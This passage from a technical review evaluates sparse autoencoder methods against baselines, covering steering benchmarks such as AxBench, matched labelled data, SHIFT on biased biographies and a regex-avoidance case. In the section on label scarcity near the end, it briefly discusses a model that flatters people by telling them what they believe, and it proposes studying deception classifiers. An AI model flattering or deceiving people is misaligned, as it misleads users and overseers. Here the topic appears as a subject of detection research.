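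### Interpretability scores and steering

Researchers often treat a high interpretability score as a sign that an SAE will be useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's procedure. They steered the model with 100 randomly sampled latents from each SAE, and a language model judged whether the output expressed the latent's labelled concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

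They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298, meaning the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this link comes from how the test works, since a latent with a wrong label tends to score poorly on both measures.

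Much of the association also seems to come from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average $\tau$ fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The average was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative among those with more than 500. Someone choosing between two designs at the same sparsity would therefore learn little about steering from their interpretability scores.

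The researchers then selected latents for steering by measuring how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering scores rose by about 52% over the best earlier selection method, and the link between steering and interpretability disappeared. For steering, the choice of latent may matter more than the average quality of the dictionary. This experiment compared SAEs only with other SAEs, so it isn't evidence that the improved steering would beat prompting the model.

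### When a random or outside baseline becomes obligatory

Comparisons within the family are still worth running because they hold the task, the model and the training data fixed, so a designer can trace a difference to the change that caused it. Knowing that two versions of an SAE both score 0.10 below a probe doesn't help a designer decide which sparsity penalty to keep. Some faults, such as absorption, also have no counterpart in outside methods. Absorption happens when a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs, and a probe for a single concept has no other latents that could replace it. For a paper that claims only to have reduced absorption, other SAEs trained on the same data are the right comparison, provided the difference exceeds the noise.

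A random baseline is necessary when someone treats an SAE's score itself, and not just the difference between SAEs' scores, as evidence that training has found the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues propose training their three baselines alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and comparing scores on each metric separately. Results depend heavily on which part is random, so the most important baseline randomises the part that the metric measures, which is the encoder for probing and at least the decoder for editing. The score of any trivial strategy, such as always answering "not active", also belongs in the comparison.

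Claims that SAEs are a better way to break down activations should be tested against other ways of doing so. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison for interpretability and found that Gemma Scope's latents clearly beat single network units, principal components and raw activation dimensions. Reconstruction scores need outside baselines too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models almost all the variation in activations lies along a single direction, because a few dimensions take enormous values. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation, but keeping only that direction would already explain about 99.9%. The SAEs left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained, though they still reconstructed this remainder better than 64 principal components did.

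A claim that an SAE is useful for a task needs a comparison with the outside methods that suit the task. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, compared eight SAE architectures with ordinary probes on probing tasks. A team that argues SAEs are improving fast enough to become useful has to show the gap to the outside method at each step, and has to update that method whenever people find better ways of training it. The compute needed is seldom a good reason to omit baselines. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each frozen SAE, the same as for a trained one, and an SAE with random weights throughout needs no training beyond setting a threshold.

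## Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines for steering

Someone who wants a chatbot to bring up baseball can ask it to, or train it further on texts about baseball, without using an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark to compare these options with SAEs and other ways of editing activations on a shared set of concepts. In the steering half of the benchmark, prompting performed best by a wide margin and SAEs ranked near the bottom. Two later teams have argued that choosing better latents closes much of the gap.

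### How AxBench scores steering

The concepts in AxBench come from SAE labels. Wu and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). At each of these four sites, they took 500 latents with automatically written labels and treated each label as a concept. A language model then wrote 144 training examples per concept, some containing the concept and some not, so the labelled data was easy to produce.

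In the steering half, a method has to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. There are ten instructions per concept. Five of them serve to choose how strong the intervention should be, and the other five to score it. A language model acts as judge and rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it responds to the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The score for the answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

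$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen print some real cases. They clamped a latent labelled "alcohol" and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is

$$\frac{3}{\frac12+\frac12+1} = 1.5,$$

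slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. With a "China" latent, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. Their ordinary average is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. Steering harder usually puts more of the concept into an answer and damages the rest of it, and the harmonic mean gives no credit for an answer that has lost one quality altogether.

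### The prompting and fine-tuning baselines

For the prompting baseline, a language model receives the concept and writes an instruction telling the model under test to include that concept in every response. The researchers put this text in front of each test instruction. The baseline uses no training examples or model internals, and it has no steering strength to adjust.

The fine-tuning baselines learn from the synthetic examples. The one that later papers mostly refer to is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's weights as they are and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

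$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 2,304 rows and columns, it holds 5.3 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the correction has only 18,432. LoReFT, a relative of LoRA, trains a similarly small correction to activations instead of weights. LoRA and LoReFT both learn by ordinary next-word prediction on only the positive examples, the texts that contain the concept, so they learn to write such texts without having to learn what separates them from other texts. A linear probe or a difference of means also needs texts without the concept, because each is built on the contrast between the two sets.

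Wu and colleagues also introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction on the labelled examples both to detect the concept, like a probe, and to produce it, like a fine-tuned model. The benchmark includes two versions of SAEs. In the plain version, the researchers steer with the latent whose label supplied the concept. In the other, called SAE-A, they steer with the latent that has the highest AUROC for the concept on the training examples.

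### What the benchmark found

In the detection half of AxBench, each method must identify whether a text contains the concept. The table gives averages over the four sites. All of these averages except LoRA's also appear in Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*. The leaderboard also has a steering column, which is labeled "win rate" but contains harmonic-mean scores, several of them above 1, the maximum for a win rate.

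| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting's lead in steering comes mostly from the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B and about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, whereas LoRA scored slightly lower on the larger model than on the smaller one. This is consistent with bigger models being better at following prompts, although two models are weak evidence for a trend. On the smaller model, prompting scored 0.698 at layer 10 and 0.731 at layer 20, even though a prompt doesn't act on any particular layer. The scores differ because each layer's SAE supplied its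 own 500 concepts and because the model's answers vary from run to run. A change of concepts can therefore change the same method's score, which matters for the replies to AxBench.

The methods are much closer together in detection. Word counts reach 0.914, so most concepts can be identified from the vocabulary of the synthetic texts, and small differences above that level are weak evidence of which method gives the best understanding of the model. The exception is the plain SAE, at 0.695. Comparing it with a supervised probe is arguably lopsided because it had no labelled examples, but prompting also had only a description of the concept and reached 0.929. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raises the SAE to 0.917, about level with word counts.

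That improvement didn't carry over to steering, where SAE-A scored 0.157 against the plain SAE's 0.165. The split was starker for linear probes, which were among the best detectors and the worst steering directions of all. A latent that reliably detects a concept may do very little to produce it, so a score on one half of the benchmark can't replace a score on the other.

Newer methods have come closer to prompting. RePS, introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains a steering direction on preferences between responses. It averages 0.720 and beats prompting at one of the four sites, layer 10 of the small model. *HyperSteer* (2025), which uses a second network to write a steering vector from a description of the concept, is at the top of the leaderboard. Its listed average is 0.917, above prompting's 0.894, but it has scores at only two sites, where prompting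 averages 0.903. *HyperSteer* also describes its best version only as approaching prompting on concepts seen in training. The leaderboard gives HyperSteer 1.091 on the larger model, the same number that the paper's results table gives for prompting on unseen concepts. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and until someone settles which, HyperSteer's top place is weak evidence that any method has overtaken prompting.

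### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute much of SAEs' poor steering performance to the choice of latents. An automatic label summarises the texts on which a latent is active, but steering depends on how the latent changes the words the model writes next. They therefore distinguish input features from output features, and they devised a test for output features that takes little compute.

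They begin by asking which words a latent favours. The model has a matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by that matrix (a technique called the logit lens) yields a ranking of words, of which they keep the top 20 tokens. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and find the best-placed of those 20 tokens in the model's new predictions. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, its weight is

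$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

and the latent's output score is the value of $P$ after amplification minus its value before. For any likely token, $r/|V|$ is close to zero, so the output score is roughly the probability that the latent's favourite word comes next.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary" and its variants, which were also its top tokens, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 whose top tokens were forms of "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount produced readable sentences about a girl's messy hair. Across both Gemma models, latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, latents in the last third mostly had high output scores, and few had both.

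Arad and colleagues tested steering on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B after dropping latents with an output score below 0.1. In the results below, only the two rows marked as theirs are new measurements, and they copied the rest from Wu and colleagues.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE, as in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without a filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
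| SAE with output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement and concludes that SAEs are competitive with supervised methods. Filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reach 87% of its score at layer 20 (the paper's figure of 90.7% matches the ratio to LoRA). At both layers, they score about half as high as prompting.

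However, much of the improvement didn't come from the filter. The unfiltered SAE scored well above the AxBench result it was supposed to reproduce, and at layer 31 this unexplained rise accounts for three quarters of the whole gain. Arad and colleagues suggest that their sample of instructions or the instability of the judge may be responsible. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while Wu and colleagues had used an OpenAI model.

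A difference in the arithmetic also pushes their scores up. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging the answers. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers first and took the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose, to take an invented case, that one of two answers is all concept and ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2) and the other follows the instruction without mentioning the concept (0, 2, 2). Scored answer by answer, both get 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of

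$$\frac{3}{1+1+\frac12}=1.2.$$

Averaging the ratings before taking their harmonic mean can never lower a score, because the harmonic mean is concave. The SAEs therefore had an advantage over every copied row in the table, but we can't calculate its size without the individual ratings.

The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail the test from the SAE's average, while the other methods are still scored on them. In the researchers' sample of random latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. Suppose 40 of 100 concepts survive and average 0.55, and the other 60 would have averaged 0.20. A user with an arbitrary concept from the hundred can then expect a score of 0.34 from the SAE. The other methods might also do better on the surviving concepts than on the rest, since latents with a strong effect on particular words tend to represent concepts that are easy to express in words.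 One could test this by rescoring every method on the surviving concepts alone, and report what share of the concepts survived.

Later papers agree that the choice of latent matters but differ on how to choose it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly statistically associated with a behaviour is not the best strategy for any of several steering methods and tasks. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction often steered about as well as the top picks, perhaps because the SAE had split one concept among several latents.

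### Selecting latents with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced AxBench's labels with new ones based on human judgments, whereas Arad and colleagues kept the labels and discarded latents. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active and predict that a tag applies when this share exceeds a threshold. The better these predictions match the real tags, the better the tag serves as a label for the latent.

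They measure the match with a version of the F1 score, which balances two kinds of mistake:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN},\qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ counts tagged posts on which the latent is active enough, $FP$ counts untagged posts on which it is, and $FN$ counts tagged posts that it misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.001. The ordinary F1 score has $w=1$. In another invented example, 100 out of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a latent picks up 60 of them along with 5 others. Since $\pi = 0.01$, each false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative, and the score falls from an ordinary 0.73 to 0.57. This heavy penalty favours latents that are active almost exclusively on their topic, and the researchers found that it helped a great deal. They suspect this is because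 people often leave out tags for topics they mention in passing, so most errors in the data are missing tags.

The researchers then keep only tags that occur on at least 50 posts and latents that pass a low threshold on Arad and colleagues' output score. From what remains, they keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag in each forum. They steer Gemma-2-9B with each remaining latent, using 20 instructions from the pool that AxBench drew on, and score the answers as AxBench does. They tuned the pipeline only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the results on layer 17 and the other four forums are a cleaner test.

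On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, far above the 0.14 to 0.19 that SAEs had scored in AxBench. They didn't steer as well as prompting. The paper's full title states that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", which is true of baselines such as the difference of means but not of prompting, the simplest baseline in the comparison.

When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents under their existing labels, the scores largely agreed with AxBench's, so a more lenient judge or easier instructions probably don't explain the improvement. The latents their pipeline picked also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels, so part of the benefit comes from picking latents that steer well. Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. This is somewhat at odds with the importance Arad and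 colleagues give that score, though the strict matching may already have favoured latents with a clear effect. Switching to SAEs with more active latents also made little difference.

It is less clear why labelled examples helped here when they had done nothing for steering in SAE-A. One difference is how the concepts were chosen. SAE-A had to find a latent for each of 500 given concepts, even when none matched well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched over all tags and latents and kept only the closest pairs. They therefore tested which concepts an SAE can steer towards, while AxBench tested how well an SAE steers towards a given concept.

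### Whether the LoRA comparison is like for like

The 2026 comparison uses LoRA scores that Wu and colleagues measured on their own concepts. Nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Labels written automatically for latents can be long and abstract, while the tags are mostly short, familiar topics. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, which is direct evidence that they are easier. Jørgensen and Hansen attribute this gain to the model's better grasp of simple labels. Fine-tuning would probably have improved too. In a hypothetical case where prompting rose from 1.07 to 1.25 and LoRA gained in proportion, LoRA's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, and latents that scored 0.60 would no longer match it.

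The researchers consider whether the better scores might come from the judge understanding plain labels better. They answer that the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label. That is good evidence that the labels describe what the latents do, but it doesn't make the comparison with LoRA fair, because LoRA had no chance to benefit from the change of concepts.

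The filtering has the same effect as in Arad and colleagues' study. It keeps 50 pairs per forum out of a very large number of candidates, whereas the LoRA reference is an average over all the concepts in the benchmark. Users can also train a LoRA on any concept for which they have examples, but they have to search to find out whether a concept has a usable latent.

Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength for every concept in AxBench, using five instructions set aside for the purpose, and Arad and colleagues did the same when they reran the benchmark. A lack of individual strengths therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' low scores in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write incorrectly that AxBench applied one strength to all latents, and they present their own practice of choosing a strength for each pair as a departure. They did choose more carefully, trying 20 strengths and rotating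 the 20 instructions through repeated splits, with 15 used to choose a strength and 5 to score it. A choice based on 15 answers is less affected by chance than one based on 5, but this probably accounts for only a small part of the threefold difference.

When SAE steering is compared with prompting or fine-tuning, the strength used for each latent matters. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that latents need different strengths to produce the same effect. How crowded a latent's direction is by similar directions in the dictionary partly predicts the strength it needs, with rank correlations of up to about 0.55 in magnitude. On Qwen3-8B, one of the models they tested, crowding predicted only whether a latent responded at all. Using one strength for all latents would therefore underrate SAEs, and the usual way to avoid this is still to try many strengths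 on each latent.

The benchmark also includes a stronger fine-tuning baseline than LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B, LoReFT scored 0.777 and 0.764, while LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 with the same examples and training objective. A steering method that only matches LoRA there would therefore still score well below LoReFT. Jørgensen and Hansen's result has also not yet generalized to another model, because their attempt to steer Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs did not work well.

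The judge probably underrates SAE steering, because steered answers often express something related to the latent's label rather than the label itself, and a strict judge misses this. Prompted answers tend to name the concept because the prompt names it. Jørgensen and Hansen reprint an answer about Walt Disney's life from a model steered with a latent labelled as ornithology. It describes Disney as a small, plain bird that grew up among finches, and the judge rated the concept 0. In another example, a "Spain" latent led the model to write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge again gave 0. A small trial with Danish students found human raters somewhat more generous than the model judge on some ratings but no clear bias between methods, and the researchers want a larger study.

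The only like-for-like comparison in the 2026 paper is between SAE latents and prompting, on the same pairs and instructions and with the same judge. The SAEs scored lower than prompting overall but came close on the concept rating. Supporting the claim about fine-tuning would require training LoRA and LoReFT on posts with the same tags and scoring them on the same instructions. A difference of means on those posts would take almost no compute and would show whether the SAE's dictionary contributed anything beyond the tags.

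### Whether prompting is an unfair rival

Prompting is a fair baseline if the claim is that people should use SAEs to control a chatbot's output, because they could type an instruction instead. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that this baseline can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection has some merit, because prompting draws on extensive training in the skill that AxBench measures, and getting a model to talk about a given topic is a task especially well suited to prompting. But that training is already in the model the user has. Jørgensen and Hansen accept the comparison for practical purposes, and they describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

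If anything, AxBench understates how well prompting can work. It uses one automatically written prompt per concept, without revising it after seeing the answers, but tries several steering strengths for each SAE latent and picks one using five instructions. A fairer version would write several prompts per concept and pick one using the same five instructions.

Prompting is a less important baseline when the claim is about what a latent means. A researcher who clamps a latent labelled "baseball" wants to know whether it makes the model write about baseball, so the relevant controls are random latents and wrong labels. The prompted model's concept rating is still useful as a ceiling, since it shows how high the judge's rating gets when the model is told to write about the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen use it this way when arguing that their labels are correct. Comparing an SAE with prompting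 also doesn't show whether the SAE gives better directions than the difference of means or ReFT-r1.

Prompting is also unsuitable for some tasks. One can't easily talk a model out of suspecting that it is being tested, and a base model not trained to follow instructions may not obey a request. Prompts can also fail under attack. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that when the goal is to keep a model from expressing a concept, its trained steering directions withstood prompt-based attacks that broke prompt defences. Steering has the best prospects in cases like these, but a prompting baseline is still needed to test the claim that prompting fails. The experiment above is convincing only because the researchers also ran the prompt defence and found that it failed.

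The complaint about instruction-following does not apply to fine-tuning, because LoRA and LoReFT learn the concept from examples. Any steering method that uses labelled examples, including the tag-based pipeline, should therefore be compared with them on the same examples. When a method is presented as steering towards new concepts without examples, fine-tuning cannot be used as a baseline and prompting becomes the essential comparison. *HyperSteer* was tested on concepts held out of its training, and prompting was the only AxBench baseline that could be run on them.

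## Matching the labelled data each method uses

Giving two methods the same labelled examples requires counting the labels used at every stage, but researchers often count only those used for training. Someone may describe an SAE detector as unsupervised after using a few hundred labelled texts to pick its layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues list matched supervision and checks for leaked data among the requirements for strong evidence that a latent predicts something.

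### A ledger of labels

One remedy is to record every decision that depended on knowing the right answers. The table below does this for a detection task, such as flagging requests for help with fraud. Each cell shows whether the method uses labels at that point. A label is the right answer attached to an example, and a description is the short text attached to a latent.

| Method | Training | Choosing latents | Choosing layer, strength or prompt | Setting the threshold | Writing descriptions |
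|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | – | yes, for the layer | yes | – |
| SAE with automatic descriptions | no | no, someone searches the descriptions | often, for the layer | yes | no, a language model writes them |
| SAE with latents chosen by labels | only for a probe on top | yes | often, for the layer | yes | – |
| Prompted classifier | no | – | yes, if someone revises the prompt after seeing errors | only if it gives a score | – |
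| Few-shot fine-tuned model | yes | – | yes, for the learning rate and stopping point | only if it gives a score | – |

For steering, the count of labelled data includes the labels used to choose the steering strength instead of those used to set a threshold. Test labels count only if someone uses them to make a choice. If a researcher tries a latent at each of 26 layers and reports the best test score, the whole test set counts as selection data.

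AUROC can hide the labels needed to set a threshold, because it is computed without a cut-off. A detector built without labels can have a good AUROC and still be unusable until someone labels enough traffic to decide when it should raise an alarm. Descriptions can also hide labels. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen's forum tags were human judgments.

Choosing a latent takes few labels, but too few are dangerous. Suppose that a useless latent is active on a random half of all texts. It agrees with $n$ labels by luck with probability $2^{-n}$, so among 16,384 useless latents the expected number that look perfect is

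$$16{,}384 \times 2^{-n} = 2^{14-n}.$$

With 10 labels, about 16 useless latents are expected to match the labels perfectly by chance, and with 20 labels the expected number falls below 0.02. These figures are rough because real latents are usually active on far fewer texts and often overlap. A dense probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,305 parameters and can fit almost any labelling of up to 2,305 examples exactly, so it depends on a penalty on large weights to generalise from 20. This is a reason to expect SAE probes to do better when labels are scarce, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested that case, among others, and found no consistent gain from adding SAE probes to ordinary methods.

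### Equal pools and learning curves

The simplest way to match labelled data is to give every method the same pool of labelled examples and allow any use of them. With a pool of 200, a linear probe might use 150 examples for training and 50 for choosing the layer and threshold. A prompted classifier could use the same 200 to choose among several prompts, or include some in the prompt as examples. This is stricter than giving each method the same training set, because it also counts the labels used to choose settings such as the layer or prompt.

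When every method gets the same amount of labelled data, the result holds only for that amount. A learning curve shows each method's score at a range of amounts. The numbers below are invented. The prompted classifier uses a fixed prompt and no labels.

| Labelled examples | Dense probe | SAE probe | Prompted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
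| 300 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The SAE probe leads the dense probe by 0.03 at 100 labels and trails it by 0.02 at 300. If the gap changes steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, the curves cross at about $100 \times 3^{0.6} \approx 190$. A paper that tested only at 100 labels and one that tested only at 1,000 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same methods. The curves plausibly cross because an SAE probe has less to fit but can't use information its latents don't capture.

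This curve supports choosing the SAE probe over the dense probe on this task when fewer than about 190 labels are available. It doesn't show that SAEs are better in general, or that anyone should use this SAE probe. The prompted classifier performs best with up to 100 labels, and the dense probe performs best from 300 labels. The SAE probe beats the dense probe at three of the five sizes tested but is never the best of the three methods, so it would add nothing to the toolkit at those sizes.

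The crossing point is also uncertain. With ten labels, the result depends heavily on which ten texts are in the pool, so each point on the curves should average several random draws. Better tuning of either probe would move the crossing too.

### When no method may have the decisive labels

Sometimes the number of labels is irrelevant because none of them separates what the researcher wants from what the researcher doesn't want. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues built such a case from a set of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Let $y$ be 0 for the professors and 1 for the nurses. A classifier that recognises professions and one that recognises gender give the same answer on every training example,

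$$f_{\text{profession}}(x) = f_{\text{gender}}(x) = y,$$

so no amount of this data can favour one over the other. The decisive labels are those on male nurses and female professors, which appeared only in a balanced set for testing. A linear classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, got 61.9% of professions right on the balanced set, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time.

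The researchers then applied SHIFT. They identified the 67 SAE latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training set. A person inspected the texts that most activated each latent and the words it most affected, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. The researchers set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They used the biased labels for training, for finding the latents and for any retraining. Human judgment replaced the decisive labels.

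The table shows their results beside those in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later Alignment Forum post that used the same model and biographies. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Decisive labels used | Accuracy on profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | none | 61.9 | 24.4 |
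| Concept bottleneck probe | none | 83.3 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | none | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | none | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| 55 network units chosen by gender labels | yes | 75.5 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents chosen by gender labels | yes | 88.5 | 62.9 |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | none | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | none | 86.5 | – |
| Classifier trained on the balanced set | yes | 93.0 | 91.9 |

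The concept bottleneck probe, which sees only how close a text's representation is to each of a list of concepts, had the same labels as SHIFT. The two rows with 55 chosen units or latents had more. Marks and colleagues gave up on having a person choose the units without the extra labels, because a person could hardly interpret any of them, and used the balanced set to choose them instead. SHIFT still did better. A result is stronger when the losing method had more labels, so this is good evidence that the latents were better than single units for this purpose. The latents chosen by a person also did better on the worst group than those chosen with gender labels.

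The post showed that the task didn't need an SAE. An ordinary probe did as well as SHIFT with retraining when it was trained on the biased data with pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" removed. This baseline is fair in its use of labelled data, since it also uses no decisive labels. But it requires someone to know beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can in principle reveal a cue that nobody had suspected.

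Deleting words works here because a few individual words indicate gender, and SHIFT seems to have relied on this too. Ten of its 55 latents came from an SAE on the model's embeddings, the numbers assigned to each token before the model processes any context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. On a different model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the words were deleted, so the task hardly needed a language model.

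SHIFT's classifier read layer 4, where deletion scored 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT without retraining and well below SHIFT with it. Deletion matches SHIFT only at layer 1. If someone chose layer 1 because it did best on the balanced set, that choice used the decisive labels that the comparison was meant to exclude. A fair rerun would fix the layer in advance or choose it by accuracy on held-out biased data, for both deletion and SHIFT.

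### Whether the scarcity is real

Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and said he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He maintained that the conceptual argument still held, because interpretability could solve a problem that almost no other technique has a chance of solving. He was impressed that people could remove a known cue without labelled data isolating it, but he wasn't sure that interpretability helped them discover the cue. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the objectionable part.

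Marks is right that the biased data can't settle the matter and that outside information is needed. Reading latents is one way to supply it, but token deletion also does so by editing the texts, and it needs no access to the model's internals. His argument therefore depends on there being cues that people can recognise in a latent but can't edit out of the input. The biographies don't test this, because gender is easy to delete from them.

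SHIFT may also have benefited from unlabelled examples that go against the correlation between gender and profession. The person judging the latents read texts from the Pile, a large general collection that presumably includes male nurses and female professors. A member of the SHIFT team disputes that these texts helped, and strongly expects that the latents would have been just as easy to interpret from the biased biographies alone. That would be simple to test. Whatever the result, a comparison with no decisive labels should state which unlabelled texts each method could see.

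Another researcher asked Marks whether such data would be this scarce in practice. The researcher expected it would not be if people put significant effort into creating it, as they would into interpretability. This is a strong objection to using the biographies as a model of real work, because someone could look for biographies of male nurses in the time it takes to inspect 67 latents.

The objection is weaker where people can't label correctly even with more effort. Marks's example is a model that might tell people either what it believes is correct or what they already think is correct. Where people are unknowingly wrong, they will label the flattering answer as correct, and more labelling repeats the mistake. They could label easier questions whose answers they can check, but would then have to trust that the model behaves the same way on hard ones. This is the best case for interpretability.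 When the post on deleting words appeared, its author knew of no research that tried to separate concepts like flattery and correctness in models that score answers. The post proposes testing SHIFT on deception classifiers, where the probe has to rely on more than individual words.

### Stopping a model from writing regular expressions

The best-known practical case concerns regular expressions, patterns that programmers use to search text. The company Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to find bugs, and wanted those tests to contain no regular expressions. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues described their solution in *Sieve*, a December 2024 post for Tilde Research. They used SAE latents to detect when the model was using a regular expression and to steer it away. According to Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, this was, if true, the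 first known use of SAEs on a real-world problem.

The rivals differed widely in the data they had.

| Method | Labelled data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | none | the company had tried and discarded it |
| A second model that rewrites answers | none | the company had tried and discarded it |
| Detection and steering with probe directions | a dataset the researchers built | did worse than the SAE |
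| Detection and steering with SAE latents | none to train the dictionary | did best |
| Discarding outputs with regular expressions and trying again | none, a text search finds them | not among the baselines |

The SAE was trained without labels, but on plenty of relevant text. According to Tilde Research's model card *sieve_coding*, its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were trained on one billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. If the researchers chose latents by looking for those active on code containing regular expressions, those examples also count as data the method used.

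Labels were scarce even though a program can check whether code contains a regular expression, because the behaviour is hard to isolate. Code with regular expressions tends to handle text, so a probe trained on an ordinary sample may learn to detect text handling. Building pairs that differ only in the regular expression takes care. Marks called this "tricky and annoying" and contrasted it with tasks where good data is structurally difficult to get. He put the chance that the researchers had merely been unlucky with their probe data at about 30%, and guessed that someone skilled at making synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAE. The researchers proposing the SAE also built the probe's dataset, so they may not have put equal effort into both methods.

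Marks found it more surprising that steering had fewer side effects than prompting. The task's instructions were long, and when the company changed the prompt to forbid regular expressions, the model started to break other rules. He suspected that larger models would follow such instructions without help. Label scarcity doesn't explain this part of the result, because a prompt needs no labels.

The most serious gap is the last row. A commenter pointed out that one could detect a regular expression in the output and sample again, and a member of the SAE team replied that they hadn't considered this and expected it to do well. If a model breaks each of $k$ independent rules with probability $p$, the average number of attempts per acceptable answer is

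$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^k}.$$

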